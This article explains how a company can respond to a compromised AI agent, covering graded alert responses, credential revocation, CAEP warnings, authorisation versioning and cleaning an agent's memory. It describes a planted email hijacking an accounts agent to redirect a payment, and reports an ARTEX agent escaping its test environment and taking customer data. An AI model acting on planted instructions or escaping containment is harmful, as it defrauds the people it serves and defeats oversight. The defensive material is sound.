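Current attack tools are conspicuous. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that one group using ARTEX caused more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, at up to 2,900 a minute. A service can block that pattern with little risk to legitimate customers. Blocking network addresses works less well because the attackers change them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that such tools "trade stealth for speed", and warned that later ones may be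 stealthier.

### Six responses to an alert

A company has several options between ignoring an alert and shutting the agent down. The right one depends on how likely a compromise is and how much harm the agent could do before somebody investigates.

| **Response** | **For the accounts agent** | **When it fits** | **Cost if the alert is false** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Log** | Keep a fuller record and let it work | Weak evidence and easily reversed actions | Storage, and more private mail in the logs |
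| **Slow down** | Delay payments by two hours and limit downloads | Harm that grows with speed or volume | Late work |
| **Ask for approval** | Hold one payment until a person confirms it | A single risky action | A few minutes of somebody's time |
| **Narrow authority** | Pay only bank accounts that were on file last week | Suspicion about one type of action | Some honest payments wait |
| **Pause** | Stop all work but leave the machine and memory untouched | A probable hijacking | Staff take over the invoices |
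| **Revoke** | Cancel its credentials and sessions | A copied credential or a confirmed compromise | Every service needs reconnecting |

Slowing an agent down can be effective. With a limit of five deletions an hour, the 100 deletion attempts in the Azure case would have taken 20 hours instead of seven minutes. Such a limit would do little against a fraudulent payment, which needs only one request.

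A response is worth its cost when:

chance of compromise × loss the response would prevent > cost of the response

Shutting down an agent should be credited only with preventing losses that the less disruptive measures already in place, such as a phone call, would not have prevented.

### One alert on the accounts agent

Suppose that at ten o'clock on a Monday, the accounts agent reads an email from its regular paper supplier, changes the supplier's bank details and orders a payment of $2,400 to the new account. A detector raises a medium-risk alert. About one in ten such alerts has been real in the past. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

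If the company only logs the event, its expected loss is 10% of $2,400, or $240. A two-hour delay gives somebody time to investigate but doesn't by itself show whether the payment is legitimate. Holding the payment while a clerk calls the supplier, on a number the company already had, costs about $10 in staff time and removes nearly all of the expected loss. Meanwhile, the company can restrict the agent to paying bank accounts that were on file last week. This causes almost no disruption unless another supplier has just changed banks.

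Pausing the agent is harder to justify. Staff would have to process the day's ten invoices by hand at $12 each, or $120 in total. With the payment held and the agent's authority narrowed, a hijacked agent could still do damage, such as forwarding private mail, and the company might put that loss at $500. At a 10% chance of compromise, a pause would cost $120 to prevent an expected loss of $50. It becomes worthwhile only when the chance exceeds 24%. If the company paused the agent after every alert of this kind, it would spend $1,080 on nine unnecessary pauses, on average, for each real hijacking it interrupted.

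Revoking everything would take even more of an administrator's time, perhaps another three hours. It would be worth doing early if the payment order had come from an unfamiliar machine, because pausing the agent doesn't stop a thief who has its token. This order came from the usual machine and used the usual hardware-held key, so theft is unlikely.

If the supplier confirms the new account by phone, the company releases the payment and lifts the restriction, having lost $10 and a couple of hours. If the supplier knows nothing about the account, a compromise is almost certain, and the company should pause the agent and cancel its access.

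The right response also depends on when the alert arrives. If it arrives on a Friday evening and no invoice is due until Monday, pausing the agent disrupts very little.

The approval request should show the old and new account numbers, taken from the supplier record and the payment order, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive summary. If nobody answers, the payment should stay on hold. The payment service should enforce this rule, since a planted note could make the agent forget a rule stored in its memory.

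Companies can require human approval for only a small share of an agent's actions. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, has proposed ways for agents to act on people's behalf that send them consent requests through a separate channel, such as a phone. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that this approach can't keep up with the number of actions autonomous agents take.

### Revoking access everywhere it has spread

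Revoking a credential, which means cancelling it before it expires, doesn't always take effect at once. Some services look up each access token when they receive it, so a cancelled token fails at the next request. Others check only the issuer's signature and the expiry time written in the token, so they may accept a cancelled token until it expires, up to an hour later. The company can block access during that time by also suspending the agent's account at the service.

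The refresh token has to be revoked at the same time. Because one approval may have produced several working tokens, it is safer to revoke the approval itself. In the Azure intrusion, Microsoft found five tokens issued to the identity used to do the damage. Four of them supported deletions, so revoking any one of those would have left the other three.

Once the issuer revokes an API key, every copy stops working, whereas deleting one copy leaves the others usable. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets, tested an ARTEX build on a simulated code repository containing nine planted credentials. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them. It recovered one key from the repository's history, even though the very next change to the code had removed it. The model declined to use the credentials, so the test shows only how easily an agent finds them.

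A key in public code is an exception to the graded responses. Microsoft and GitGuardian advise revoking or replacing it without waiting for signs of abuse, according to Help Net Security.

A company that replaces a key should first find out which programs depend on it. If the accounts agent shares its key with the payroll software, cutting off the agent also stops payroll. In an emergency the company may have to accept that outage, but listing the dependencies beforehand means it won't be surprised. Help Net Security recommends searching the logs afterwards for new keys, accounts and permissions that the compromised identity created, because the attacker could use any of them to get back in.

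The attacker may also have used one credential to collect others. The intruder in the Azure case retrieved access keys for storage accounts, and those keys would probably have kept working after Microsoft's customer disabled the stolen identity. After a theft from a vault, the company has to replace every secret the thief could have read, starting with those that open the most sensitive systems.

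Sessions and sub-agents are easy to overlook. The accounts agent may still be logged in to several suppliers' websites, each with its own cookie and each needing a separate logout. If it delegated work to a second agent, that agent may have its own token. OAuth lets a program exchange one token for another, but cancelling the first doesn't automatically cancel the second. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations, so for now the company needs its own list of which agent gave access to which.

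### Passing the warning to other services

An attacker can act within minutes, so an administrator who has to cut off an agent's access at ten services one by one will be too slow. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), an OpenID Foundation standard, lets one system warn the others automatically. The warning usually comes from the identity provider, the central service that handles an organisation's logins.

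Suppose the company's identity provider concludes that the accounts agent is compromised. It uses CAEP to send a short signed message to each service that has subscribed to its warnings. The message identifies the agent, the time and the type of event, such as a revoked session or a changed credential. The payment service verifies the signature and finds the matching account. CAEP leaves the response to the service, which might end the session, refuse the agent's current tokens or require a new login.

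A service needs an address to receive warnings about a compromised agent. It also has to agree with the sender on how to identify the agent, track which sessions and tokens belong to the agent, and be able to cancel them before they expire. If the agent uses a finance manager's login, a warning about that login could lock out the manager too. A database that accepts only a pasted API key probably wouldn't receive a warning.

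Okta and Microsoft both offer products that use CAEP or closely related signals, but there seem to be no reliable figures on how many business applications act on these signals, especially for agents. The standard developed around people's sessions and devices, and Ganesan proposes extending the idea to agents. In the Agent Authenticator design, the program that guards an agent's keys subscribes to Shared Signals, the framework underlying CAEP, and destroys the keys when the identity provider revokes the agent. It also sends its own warning if the agent's machine fails a later attestation check.

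### Orders approved before the alert

Even quick revocation can miss an action that is already under way. Suppose the accounts agent's software approves a payment at 9:58 and places it in a queue. The alert arrives at 10:00 and restricts the agent to known bank accounts. At 10:03, the program that handles the queue sends the payment because it was already approved.

Shajari's system, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), would use version numbers to stop that payment. ACCA works out how much authority the current evidence and policy justify, up to a ceiling set by the principal, and advances the version number whenever the result changes. The alert would have changed the agent's authority, and therefore the version number, before the payment left the queue.

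In Shajari's example, the number changes from 41 to 42 after the order is approved because new evidence has reduced the agent's trading limit, even though nobody has edited a policy or cancelled a credential. The agent may not have changed either, since a severe market disruption alone could make its earlier test results inapplicable.

ACCA can also reduce authority gradually. The trading agent might go from trading on its own to taking smaller positions, then to needing human approval for each order, then to only making recommendations. If new evidence restores confidence, its authority can grow again up to the ceiling. A higher number on the counter shows that the agent's authority has changed, but not whether it grew or shrank.

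The checkpoint has to control the last step before the action takes effect. If the accounts agent's software checked the number and then put the payment in another queue, the same gap would open again. Shajari notes that the strength of the protection depends on how the final system commits an action. The tests all used prepared scenarios in one simulated trading domain, so they do not show that ACCA can prevent harm by real agents. Shajari also acknowledges that capable existing authorisation systems may already respond to such changes.

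### New keys for a thief, a clean memory for a hijacked agent

Replacing a stolen token works because the thief's only advantage was the token. A hijacked agent would use the new token to keep following the same planted instruction, and might even reveal the token if told to.

| | **What stops it** | **What fails if done alone** | **What to check before restarting** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credential theft** | Revoke the credential and anything obtained with it | Restarting the agent | How the credential leaked |
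| **Session hijacking** | End the session and secure the account or channel that gives orders | Replacing the agent's API keys | Who else can use the channel |
| **Hijacked agent** | Pause it, remove the planted text and clean its memory | Issuing new keys | Whether other agents read or saved the same text |

Restarting the accounts agent clears its context, the text the model is currently processing, but usually does not clear its saved memory. The malicious email may also still be in the mailbox, where the agent will find it again. The company has to quarantine the email, search for notes derived from it, and check saved skills, standing instructions and stored approvals. If the notes record their sources, an administrator can remove those that came from the email. Otherwise, it may be safer to restore a copy of the memory from before the email arrived, even though some legitimate notes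 will be lost.

At first, the company often won't know which kind of compromise it faces. A cautious order of work would be:

1. Cancel the agent's access at the services and pause the agent without restarting it.
2. Copy the evidence.
3. Find and remove the cause, including anything in memory.
4. Issue new credentials.

Responders should cancel the agent's access first, because this doesn't erase anything on its machine. They should issue new credentials last, because a thief still on the machine could steal them or a malicious instruction still in the agent's memory could cause it to leak them.

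### What to save

A restart can destroy the best evidence, because the context may contain the planted text and show when the agent began to follow it. Before anyone restarts or cleans up the agent, the company should copy its context, memory, trace, standing instructions, tool settings and model version. It should also ask whoever runs the mail, database and payment services to keep their logs, which may otherwise be deleted on a schedule. If the agent read a web page, the company needs a copy of the version the agent received.

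Microsoft has published a guide to investigating AI activity in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI services using the records those products keep. Ganesan proposes a record designed for investigations. The authenticator would write an entry each time it signed or refused an action, naming the agent, the person whose mandate applied, the target and the outcome. Each entry would be signed with a key the agent can't use and cryptographically linked to the previous entry.

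Each request would include a reference to the latest entry in the record, so the services receiving it could later show whether somebody had altered the history. An administrator could still stop the recorder, but that would leave a gap. The record would also omit most local work. Changing a file on the agent's own machine needs no credential, so any entry for it would come from the agent's own software and deserve less trust.

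Good records matter partly because attackers rarely help investigators. In 2026, a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped its test environment and took customer data from WorkOS, which makes login software. WorkOS's monitoring didn't flag the bulk download. Help Net Security reports that the researcher came forward and deleted the data, which an ordinary thief would not have done.

### Enrolling the agent again

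After the clean-up, the company should treat the accounts agent much as it would a new one. It should repeat the March checks, issue new keys and draw up a new list of permissions, leaving out any that nobody can explain. It can still use the old behavioural baseline if it can establish when the compromise began and discard everything after that date.

The agent could then return in stages. For the first week it might prepare payments for a person to approve. Next it might pay known accounts up to $500, and later go back to its old limit of $5,000. The length of each stage is a matter of judgment. Even 50 clean sessions in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, so the daily cap and the approval of new bank accounts should remain.

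Restoring the agent unchanged would leave it open to the same attack. If a planted email caused the payment, for example, the company could remove the agent's permission to edit bank details and give that job to a person or a separate program. This would take some staff time on each genuine change, but suppliers rarely change banks.

### Official guidance

Official advice on agent identity is still general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a concept paper on the subject through its cybersecurity centre. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the paper in April 2026 and found that it set out five focus areas but gave no implementation guidance. A separate US programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, began in February 2026.

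Singapore's cybersecurity agency published an addendum on securing agents in October 2025 that covers identity spoofing and authentication controls. Singapore then issued a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, lists ten major risks for agent applications and ways to reduce each one, but doesn't define an identity protocol.

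In November, the FBI issued an alert on ARTEX, a tool used by attackers, reporting that they had gained privileged access in under three hours in some intrusions. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, has published recommendations for protecting public-facing applications from the tool. These measures should reduce break-ins, but they don't cover how to clean a hijacked agent's memory.

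The law also doesn't settle who pays when a response goes wrong. Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority. A payment service may delay payments to thirty suppliers if it suspends the accounts agent by mistake, or let a fraudulent payment through if it waits. Until the rules are clearer, the company and the service would be wise to agree in their contract who may suspend the agent, on what evidence, and who pays for a false alarm.
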